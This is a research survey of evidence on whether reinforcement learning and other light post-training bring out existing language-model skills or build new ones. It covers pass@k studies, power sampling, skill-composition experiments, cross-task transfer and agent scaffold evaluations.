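The number of parameters that post-training changes depends on how one measures it. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning updates only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, and that training only those parameters reproduces the full result. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticizes the use of a fixed threshold to decide whether a parameter has changed. Models often store parameters with only two or three significant digits, so a change of 0.001 is lost to rounding in a parameter near 1 but not in one near 0.01. Using a method that accounts for this rounding, the paper found that two reinforcement learning runs left 54% and 36% of the parameters unchanged, compared with 2.8% for a supervised run.

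Even from an accurate count of the parameters that training changed, we could infer little about how much skill the model gained. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model could store nearly 90 megabytes of new facts.

Measuring the change in bits removes most of this problem, but even a very small change can connect two skills that the model never used together. Suppose a model can add a list of numbers and can divide, but never divides the sum by the length of the list. A small adjustment that passes the result of one procedure to the other would let it calculate averages. Probes would find both procedures intact, and deleting a few neurons would undo the change, just as with a wrapper. Almost all the machinery would be old, yet the model could not calculate an average in one go before the adjustment.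 If a prompt that told it to add first and then divide had already worked, the adjustment only made an existing ability easier to use. Otherwise, it would be reasonable to say that the model had learned something, even if the change took very few bits.

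## Does reinforcement learning bring out old skills or build new ones?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may build new skills, even though it works from a model's own attempts and can only reinforce something the model has already produced at least once. It changes only a small number of token choices, which fits the view that it just brings out existing skills. But each round of training changes what the model is likely to try next, so a long series of small steps can end far from where it began. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves also learned from their own attempts, and they went on to beat the best human players.

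### One attempt and 256 attempts

Researchers in this dispute usually let a model try each problem many times and check whether it ever succeeds. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises to 60%, while pass@256 can rise by only about 0.6 points. A user who asks once sees a large improvement, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

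If p is one in a million, 256 attempts contain a success only about once in 3,900 tries, and reinforcement learning has almost nothing to work with. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of attempts at each problem and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, the model would need about 125,000 groups of eight on average to get its first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning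 Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns least from the problems that most need a new approach.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and it can fall at large k even as pass@1 rises. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that training can make success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others. For example, on a test with two problems, the base model might solve them 20% and 2% of the time, and the trained model 95% and 0.1% of the time. If attempts are independent, training raises pass@1 from 11% to about 48% but lowers pass@100 from about 93% to about 55%.

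| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 33% | 62% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 48% | 50% | 51% | 61% |

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such crossings in almost all its tests, which used values of k up to 1,024. The mathematics tests compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on six benchmarks ranging from the school problems of GSM8K to the competition problems of AIME24. Other tests covered programming and problems with diagrams, where the starting models had already had some post-training.

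The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. The other two subjects showed the same trend. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. The base model could solve nearly every AIME24 problem that the trained model could.

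Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which by itself would lower pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues therefore made the trained model's sampling more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher. With all six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

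They also argue that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions, because it assigned them high probability. The evidence for this is weaker, since it covers two problems and the measure is an average over tokens. If the base model gave one crucial token in a 1,000-token solution a one-in-a-million chance, the measure would change by only about 1.4%. A solution could therefore look ordinary on average and still contain a step the base model would almost never take.

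The same study shows that pass@k can detect when training expands what a model can do. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's written solutions scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their steering experiments.

These are small models from 2024 with fairly modest training runs, and the researchers leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base can do. Cai and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which longer, carefully controlled training did so. Newer base models still have skills that show up only over many attempts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) judges base models by pass@k because format errors and luck make single attempts unreliable. It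 reports that two recent models, one from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and one from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, can solve difficult tasks without examples in the prompt, though correct attempts are infrequent.

### The same gains without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's better solutions more likely, changing how tokens are sampled from the base model should be able to do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with a method called power sampling. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Power sampling aims to pick each solution with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its original probability, so a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely as the other.

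Lowering the temperature is a more familiar way to favor likely text, but it sharpens each token choice separately, so it can give different results from power sampling. Suppose one opening has probability 0.4 and leads to a single solution, while another has probability 0.6 and leads to two equally likely solutions. At a temperature of one quarter, the openings are weighted by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, which favors the second by about 5 to 1. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 weights the complete solutions instead, giving 0.4⁴ for the first opening and 2 × 0.3⁴ for the second, which favors the first by about 1.6 to 1. Power sampling therefore tends to avoid openings that are likely themselves but lead to no particularly likely solution.

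No computer can list every possible solution, so the method approximates. It extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favors more probable text. It repeats this ten times per block and never checks the text against a correct answer.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final answer per problem. HumanEval is a programming test, and the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

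| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved about 86% of the gain from reinforcement learning for both Qwen models. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra compute, achieved 67% of it for one and 54% for the other. So a good part of the apparent gain from training comes from comparing it with a rather careless way of sampling. The Phi result is less impressive than it looks, because reinforcement learning hardly improved that model and so was easy to beat. The paper also lists the same untrained HumanEval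 score for both Qwen models, and the same untrained score for both on a science test, which may be an error.

The power sampling result is some of the best evidence that the Qwen models already had most of the skill, since the method supplied no examples or rewards and changed no parameters. It fits the definition of elicitation even better than the 13-parameter adapter does. Power sampling also kept the base model's success at large k, while the trained model's pass@k levelled off. However, it generates about nine times as many tokens for a typical MATH500 answer, and this extra computation is repeated for every new question. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), one of several follow-ups, uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

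Karan and Du have not shown that reinforcement learning only brings out skills a model already has. Two methods can reach similar scores by solving different problems. On MATH500, a gap of about 3.5 points also remained for both Qwen models.

### Lucky guesses and unreliable successes

Even a bad method eventually hits the right answer, so a high pass@k at large k may reflect guessing. AIME answers run only from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1,024 of about 64%. Guessing also favors the base model in these comparisons, because its answers vary more than the trained model's and the same number of attempts therefore includes more distinct guesses.

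Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might be guesses, so they read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they solved, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems had at least one valid solution. On AIME24, five of six did, and a seventh was too unclear to judge. Base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess would have to pass a whole set of tests. Guessing therefore can't explain the general pattern, though it may inflate individual scores, and the AIME24 sample is small.

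A more serious objection is that a skill should be dependable. If a model is right once in 50 attempts, someone without an answer key can't tell which attempt that was, and a task that needs ten such answers in a row will almost certainly fail. Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k does not measure usefulness and say they chose it to find the limits of what a model can do.

Harding and Sharadin's account also requires reliable success, so the base model, with a 2% success rate, seems to fail their test. But the way software picks tokens is one of the background conditions they allow for, and with power sampling Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves three-quarters of MATH500 problems when it gives a single final answer to each. The objection is much weaker for the problems it solves reliably this way, but remains strong for those it solves only once in hundreds of attempts under any known method.

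### Longer solutions from better steps

Wang and colleagues think that making existing steps more reliable can itself create a new capability. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model could already do every step, and training only a little more than doubled each step's success rate, but it made solving the whole problem about 70 times as likely. With ten steps, the same training would make it nearly 5,000 times as likely.

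To test this without interference from pretraining, the researchers invented problems in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, including one based on a Rubik's cube and another on knitting. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by reinforcement learning for 100 steps, using 12,800 problems that each required a single operation. They then tested the models on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row, which the models had never practiced. The researchers report that some previously unsolved problems became solvable. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

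After training, the models could do something they could not practically do before, and none of the longer solutions appeared in the training problems. But the experiment also supports the view that training sharpens existing skills, since the step-by-step rates account for much of the result. Wang and colleagues also found that performance fell on some problems. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so a model can raise its average while getting worse at particular problems, sometimes including the single steps.

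Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied how a model combines two skills, reading facts in the prompt and recalling facts from training. They wrote biographies of invented people and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to remember some of the facts. A question might then ask what the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt says who the editor is, but the model has to remember who her partner is and what he does.

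After supervised training on about 181,000 such combined questions, a model answered 90% correctly when the question followed a familiar chain of relations, such as partner and then occupation. Accuracy dropped to 18% when the chain contained a relation missing from the training questions. A model given supervised training on reading and recall separately scored 35% on familiar chains and 24% on unfamiliar ones, so having both skills was not enough to combine them well.

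Reinforcement learning on the combined questions then greatly improved the model that had practiced reading and recall separately, including on chains with unfamiliar relations, but the model that had trained directly on combined questions gained almost nothing. In tests that varied the preparation and kept the reinforcement learning the same, only the model with both component skills did well on every kind of question.

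Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can build new skills out of old ones. But the prepared model already answered a quarter to a third of the combined questions before reinforcement learning began. That gave the training plenty of successes to reinforce, so one could also describe the result as making an unreliable combination reliable. Their finding that reinforcement learning helped little when the model lacked the component skills is more robust, because it holds under either description.

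### When skills do not combine

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *OMEGA*. Their software generates problems from 40 templates, so they could control exactly what a model practiced. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time, then measured three kinds of progress separately, using harder versions of the same problems, problems that combine two practiced skills, and problems where the practiced method fails and a different idea is needed.

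The model did fairly well on harder versions of the problems it had practiced. On logic puzzles, it started at 30% and gained 61 points at the practiced difficulty and 53 points above it. Geometry scores rose by 31 points at the practiced difficulty but by only 8 above it. The gains also shrank as problems got harder. On greatest common divisor problems, even training on levels 1 to 4 left the level 5 score unchanged at 3%.

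The model rarely learned to combine skills. In one case, it improved from 13% to about 80% at counting shapes in rotated polygons and from 6% to 22% at a pattern-matching task, but barely improved on problems that needed both skills. Training on greatest common divisors of integers and on roots of polynomials did not improve performance on problems that combined the two. The best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and those gains shrank or vanished when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a similar one.

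Training produced almost no new strategies. In one task, the model practiced counting the words that can be made from a set of letters by listing the cases. The test problems needed a shortcut, counting too many words at first and then subtracting the impossible ones. After training, accuracy on problems that required a new strategy mostly stayed near zero. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. On a task about matrices, the model solved 70% of the test problems before training, but its accuracy fell by 30 points afterward, presumably because training made the practiced method harder to abandon.

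OMEGA's result probably differs from those of the other two studies because of what the models had to combine and what earned a reward. Wang and colleagues asked for the same kind of step several times in a row, and Cheng and colleagues rewarded the combination itself during reinforcement learning. In OMEGA, the model had to merge two methods and never received a reward for doing so. Practice on the parts can thus carry over to a longer chain of them, but merging them seems to need separate practice. Sun and colleagues saw the same patterns in a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but two models of this size and 1,000 problems per run are not enough to show that larger models or longer training would fail in the same way.

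### Help with problems that earn no reward

Cai and colleagues tried to get past the point where every attempt fails. Each round of their training had three stages.

1. The model attempts every problem up to 256 times. Problems that need more than 32 attempts form the "frontier", and problems that it never solves lie "beyond" it.
2. The researchers pick ten frontier problems and ten that seem to lie just beyond, and fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these.
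3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on problems of a suitable difficulty, so that enough of its attempts earn rewards.

They ran three rounds with each of five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed 538 problems, and 226 of these were solvable after the curriculum. The trained models still failed 350 problems, so they must have lost the ability to solve 38 that they could solve before.

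This shows that post-training can raise pass@256, but not that reinforcement learning did it alone. The teacher's solutions may have taught the model something new, as DeepSeek R1 did for the Qwen model that learned from it. The teacher provided only about 20 solutions per round, which is little instruction, but we can't determine from the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning how much they contributed.

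Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a recent reasoning model, but it solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on one attempt, against 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A length limit or a strict answer format may have lowered its score. If so, the gains on some of the 226 newly solvable problems came from learning to fit solutions to the test's requirements rather than from learning new mathematics.

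Ordinary reinforcement learning had one success that doesn't show in the averages. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. The finding that base models catch up evidently doesn't hold in every case, although a better fit to the test could explain this gain as well.

### When rewards are not enough

Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that a model often fails to learn problems that it sometimes gets right. They looked at training problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time, and did each training run three times. The table shows the results for these problems. The percentages don't add up to 100 because the first two columns include only problems that behaved the same way in all three runs.

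| Model | Learned | Some rewards, but not learned | No reward in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rarity of correct attempts does not seem to fully explain the gap between the two groups. The gap remained when the researchers gave every problem exactly one correct attempt among the eight used for each update, reusing old successes where necessary. Loosening the limits that GRPO places on each update did not help, and neither did fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions.

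Two further findings suggest that the difficulty lies in the model's understanding of the problems themselves. The researchers calculated how training on each problem would change the parameters. For easy problems the changes pointed in similar directions, so practice on one should help with the others, but for the unlearned problems they pointed in directions of their own. The correct answers to the unlearned problems also tended to rest on bad reasoning, according to ratings by GPT-5-mini, so rewarding those answers reinforces bad reasoning. In one example, the model was asked for the volume of a solid but mistook it for a flat square, calculated an area of 256, and divided by eight for no good reason to get the correct answer, 32.

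This strengthens the worry about lucky guesses, because some of the rare successes that pass@k counts are of this kind. But Chen and colleagues' models had at most 3 billion parameters, so they may guess more than the larger models whose solutions Yue and colleagues read. Chen and colleagues also found that training on a further 20 billion tokens of pretraining-style text brought the hard problems more into line with the rest. They did not show that models then learned those problems, but the result suggests that some gaps are easier to close before reinforcement learning than during it.

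### What counts as new

Part of this dispute is over what counts as having a capability. Wang and colleagues treat a model as lacking the capability to solve a problem if it succeeds less than about 2.3% of the time, and as having it if it succeeds at least 12.5% of the time. The lower threshold is roughly the highest success rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row. Yue and colleagues count a problem as within reach if the model solves it at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. The table applies both standards to three problems from this section, using success rates from before training.

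| Success per attempt | Success within 256 attempts | Success within 1,024 attempts | Capable, by Wang and colleagues' standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.4% | almost 100% | no |
| 0.24% (five steps at 30%) | 46% | 92% | no |
| 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.1% | no |

If training raises the success rate to 60% on the first problem and 17% on the second, Wang and colleagues would call both capabilities new, while Yue and colleagues would most likely say the base model had them already, even if both groups agreed on the numbers. Only the ability to solve the third problem would be new by both standards. Neither cut-off is natural, just as there was no natural limit for program length, so the success rates before and after training are more informative than the label.

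Other disagreements are factual, and better experiments could settle them. Researchers do not yet know whether much longer reinforcement learning, without a teacher's solutions, reliably raises success at large k. Results conflict on whether models combine separately practiced skills without being rewarded for the combination. Researchers also do not know how many of a base model's rare successes come from valid reasoning, since the checks so far cover a few dozen problems or rely on another model's ratings.

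The clearest evidence of a new skill would be a problem that a base model almost never solves but solves dependably after reinforcement learning alone. None of these experiments includes a confirmed case, partly because it is hard to verify that the base model almost never solves a problem. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a success rate of about 1% on it. Ruling out a success rate above one in a million would take about 3 million failures on a single problem.

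## How far do cheap gains carry over to unfamiliar work?

Most of these experiments tested models on problems much like the ones in their training, with short answers that a program could check. In use, models may face less familiar work. The gains from cheap post-training carry over well to a new answer format but much less predictably to a new subject, and the training can't make up for facts the model never saw. On long tasks that use tools, the score can depend as much on the software around the model as on the model.

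### Unfamiliar formats

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because around then developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, both leads shrank to about half a point, and neither was statistically significant.

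Their explanation is that the newer models had already practiced the kind of task in the test, though not necessarily the test questions. They call this "training on the test task". To check it, they gave some of the older models such practice. Those models then scored about 9 points higher than the untreated originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When both groups received the same further practice, the difference disappeared.

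Training on the practice data took little compute compared with pretraining, but the data contained about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 600,000 worked mathematics problems, enough to teach some mathematics as well as a format. Another experiment in the same study isolates the effect of format better. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are usually scored by which written-out answer the model gives the highest probability, and the newer models had no lead over older ones when scored this way. When the researchers listed the same answers under letters and asked for a letter, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. The questions required the same knowledge both times, so the newer models must have been better at answering with a letter.

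Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used far less outside information. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, first on one question with a known answer and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded each attempt that matched the most common answer among the model's 32 attempts at that question. This reward can only make the model more consistent, because it doesn't depend on the correct answers. If the most common answer is wrong, the reward reinforces that wrong answer.

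After this training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while a version that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap between them shrank from 49 points to 6. The scores from before this training came from other papers, so different prompts or grading could account for part of the change. Models trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions kept their advantage, which agrees with the evidence from pass@k and steering that imitating a stronger model can add new capabilities.

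Wang and Heckel also tried the method on hospital cases, where a model has to infer a diagnosis from the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Google's Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which was worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model from Google, rose from 69.4% to 86%. One labeled case can hardly teach a model to diagnose, so most of the improvement must have come from knowledge already in the models. Practice with the format helped each model use its existing knowledge, but the small general model still ended far below the medical one because their knowledge differed.

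The single labeled example mattered a great deal. Without it, a Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. This satisfied the agreement reward perfectly, but its accuracy was 25%. The method also took many attempts, about 41,600 per model in the mathematics experiments. The hospital test gave the model all the information at once, and Wang and Heckel did not try the harder version, in which the model must decide which examinations and scans to request.

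### Different subjects

Training a model on one subject sometimes helps it with another, but the similarity of the subjects is a poor predictor of when it will. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned separate LoRA adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, each on 10,000 examples from one dataset, and tested every adapter on all the tasks. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers. Goat is a set of arithmetic problems with large numbers, and Flipkart is an Indian online shop.

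| Fine-tuned on | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Arithmetic (Goat) | Code | Flipkart reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 63.6 |
| Worked mathematics problems | 45.0 | 5.4 | 20.5 | 46.1 |
| Arithmetic (Goat) | 13.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Code | 19.2 | 8.5 | 29.4 | 70.9 |
| Logical inference | 9.3 | 6.0 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Flipkart reviews | 14.6 | 6.0 | 21.8 | 92.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 13.0 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
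| Film reviews | 12.8 | 7.0 | 22.2 | 85.6 |

The adapter trained on each kind of task scored best on that task, but the effects on other tasks were odd. Training on code raised the school mathematics score by 9.4 points, more than training on arithmetic did, while training on mathematics slightly lowered the code score. The adapter trained on Amazon reviews made the model much worse at judging Flipkart reviews, although the two tasks are very similar.

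Krishna and colleagues compared the datasets' wording and meaning, but neither kind of similarity consistently predicted which adapters would help with mathematics. The length of the training answers seemed to matter more. Coding solutions are about as long as worked solutions to school problems, while the Goat answers are short. This is only a correlation among a few datasets, because the researchers did not vary length on its own.

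An adapter trained on the original mix of Flipkart reviews, most of them positive, scored 77.2% on film reviews. When the researchers raised the share of negative reviews to half, the film-review score fell to 57.8%, but the score on detecting toxic text rose from 39.1% to 50.1%. The training task was the same in both cases, so the adapter had also learned how often to give each answer and applied those proportions to other tasks.

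Habits of this kind could explain the worst result in the table. After training on logical inference, the model classified only 5.9% of Flipkart reviews correctly. Calling every review "neutral", one of the three labels in the inference data, would score 4.9%. The model may still have understood the reviews. A score of 85.6% on these reviews is only about 5 points better than always answering "positive", which would score about 81%.

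Small differences between the other scores deserve little weight. In Krishna and colleagues' main results, training on correctly labeled Amazon reviews gave a score of 13.0% on GSM8K, a math test. In a further comparison, the score was only 3.3% with correct labels and 4.0% with deliberately wrong ones, so the wrong labels did no harm. The setups must have differed in some way, and the 9.7-point gap between the two scores for correct labels is larger than most of the gains between subjects.

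These results all come from one small model. Skills carried over better in the password-locked models, where training on one branch of mathematics often unlocked the others. Those models were already strong in every branch, and the same lock hid their skill in all of them. An ordinary model may do badly in two subjects for unrelated reasons, so fixing one problem may not fix the other.

### New facts

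Facts are a cleaner test of what light training can bring out, because many of them can't be worked out from other facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code numbers of medical terms. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalog of symptoms and signs, ataxia (poor coordination of movement) has the code HP:0001251, which can't be inferred from anything about ataxia.

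Before training, the researchers asked the model for each code 50 times, with random sampling. They counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. They then trained an adapter on 800 pairs of terms and codes, each phrased in five ways, for 20 passes through the data. The share that the model recalled when it gave its most likely answer rose from 2.8% to 71.9%.

The model learned latent facts after 2.9 passes on average and the others after 11.4. At any point in training, it was about 2.6 times as likely to learn an unlearned latent fact next as an unlearned fact of the other kind, after adjusting for how often the codes and terms appear in medical literature (the paper's table gives the ratio as 2.72). It also learned facts sooner if it had got them right more often in the 50 attempts. The same training run therefore elicited some facts and taught others, and repeated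 sampling beforehand predicted fairly well which facts would need only elicitation.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a second catalog, the Gene Ontology, to see whether training on some facts helps with others. They trained the model on 400 pairs and tested it on others they had held back. Of 379 held-back pairs that the model did not know at the start, it got 22 (5.8%) right at some point during training. Nearly all the gains came from the 40 or so pairs that were latent, and training did practically nothing for the rest.

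The counting was generous, since one correct answer after any of the 20 passes qualified as a gain. If one wrong answer afterward likewise counts as a loss, the model lost 24 of the 43 pairs in this catalog that it had known before training. Losses were far more common among pairs outside the training set than among those in it.

The Human Phenotype Ontology has 18,961 entries, so picking the right one takes about 14 bits, and the codes for all of them would fit into about 34 kilobytes, which an adapter can easily hold. But the codes follow no common rule that a model could learn from a few examples. In school mathematics, one small adjustment can help with thousands of problems.

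### Tools and compute-equivalent gain

Long work with tools combines all these difficulties, and results on different tests are hard to compare. A 10-point improvement at answering questions may be easier or harder to get than a 10-point improvement at programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures how much more compute developers would have to spend on pretraining to get the same improvement without the enhancement:

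compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to pretrain the model and C′ is the compute needed to train a larger model that does as well without the enhancement as the first model does with it. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

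Davidson and colleagues calculated such figures from other researchers' published results. The table shows some of them. The one-time cost is a share of the original training compute, and the last column compares the cost of running the model with and without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
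| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 in programming | none | about 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | over 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |
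| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions | about 0.3% | unchanged |

A very large compute-equivalent gain can mean that more pretraining hardly helps with the task. Suppose a score rises by a points whenever pretraining compute grows tenfold. An enhancement that adds g points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(g/a). A 7-point improvement matches the effect of 5 times the compute if a is 10, but about 3,200 times if a is 2. More pretraining plausibly hardly helps with following instructions, and InstructGPT's training brought no gain on many other language benchmarks.

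The measure also doesn't separate elicitation from teaching. It covers both asking a model to reason step by step, which adds no skill, and giving it a search engine, which supplies facts. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in the individual estimates, and the techniques date from 2023 or earlier. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out that scaffolds have become much more complex since then.

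### From GPT-4 to current agents

In 2024 METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, tried to separate what a developer's post-training adds from what outsiders can add later. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and finding answers on the web. The base model, with a prompt that showed it how to act as an agent, succeeded on 5%. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same simple scaffold. This improvement was similar to the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold.

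METR then added better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. These additions raised the success rate only from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

These results suggest that competent post-training had already achieved most of the easy gains, though METR expected that substantial further gains were possible. The 25-point gain from OpenAI's post-training may be an overestimate. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, and it chose some groups of tasks because a later GPT-4 agent had completed at least one of the tasks. We also can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement was elicitation.

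METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little to gain from a different scaffold. It compared METR's default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. The comparison used time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Code did not outperform the default scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5, and neither did Codex with GPT-5. One of METR's scaffolds is a very simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats.

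### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 gave a very different result. It consists of small, turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the test, ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, on its Semi-Private set of games with two different harnesses, or scaffolds. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, so 62.7% is not simply the share of games that Astra solved.

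ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, a step known as compaction.

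| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort, but all six scores with the Provider Adapter lie within about 3 points of each other, so choosing the best of them can't explain the gap between the headline scores. The higher-scoring runs with the adapter also cost less. At maximum effort, the whole test cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 without it.

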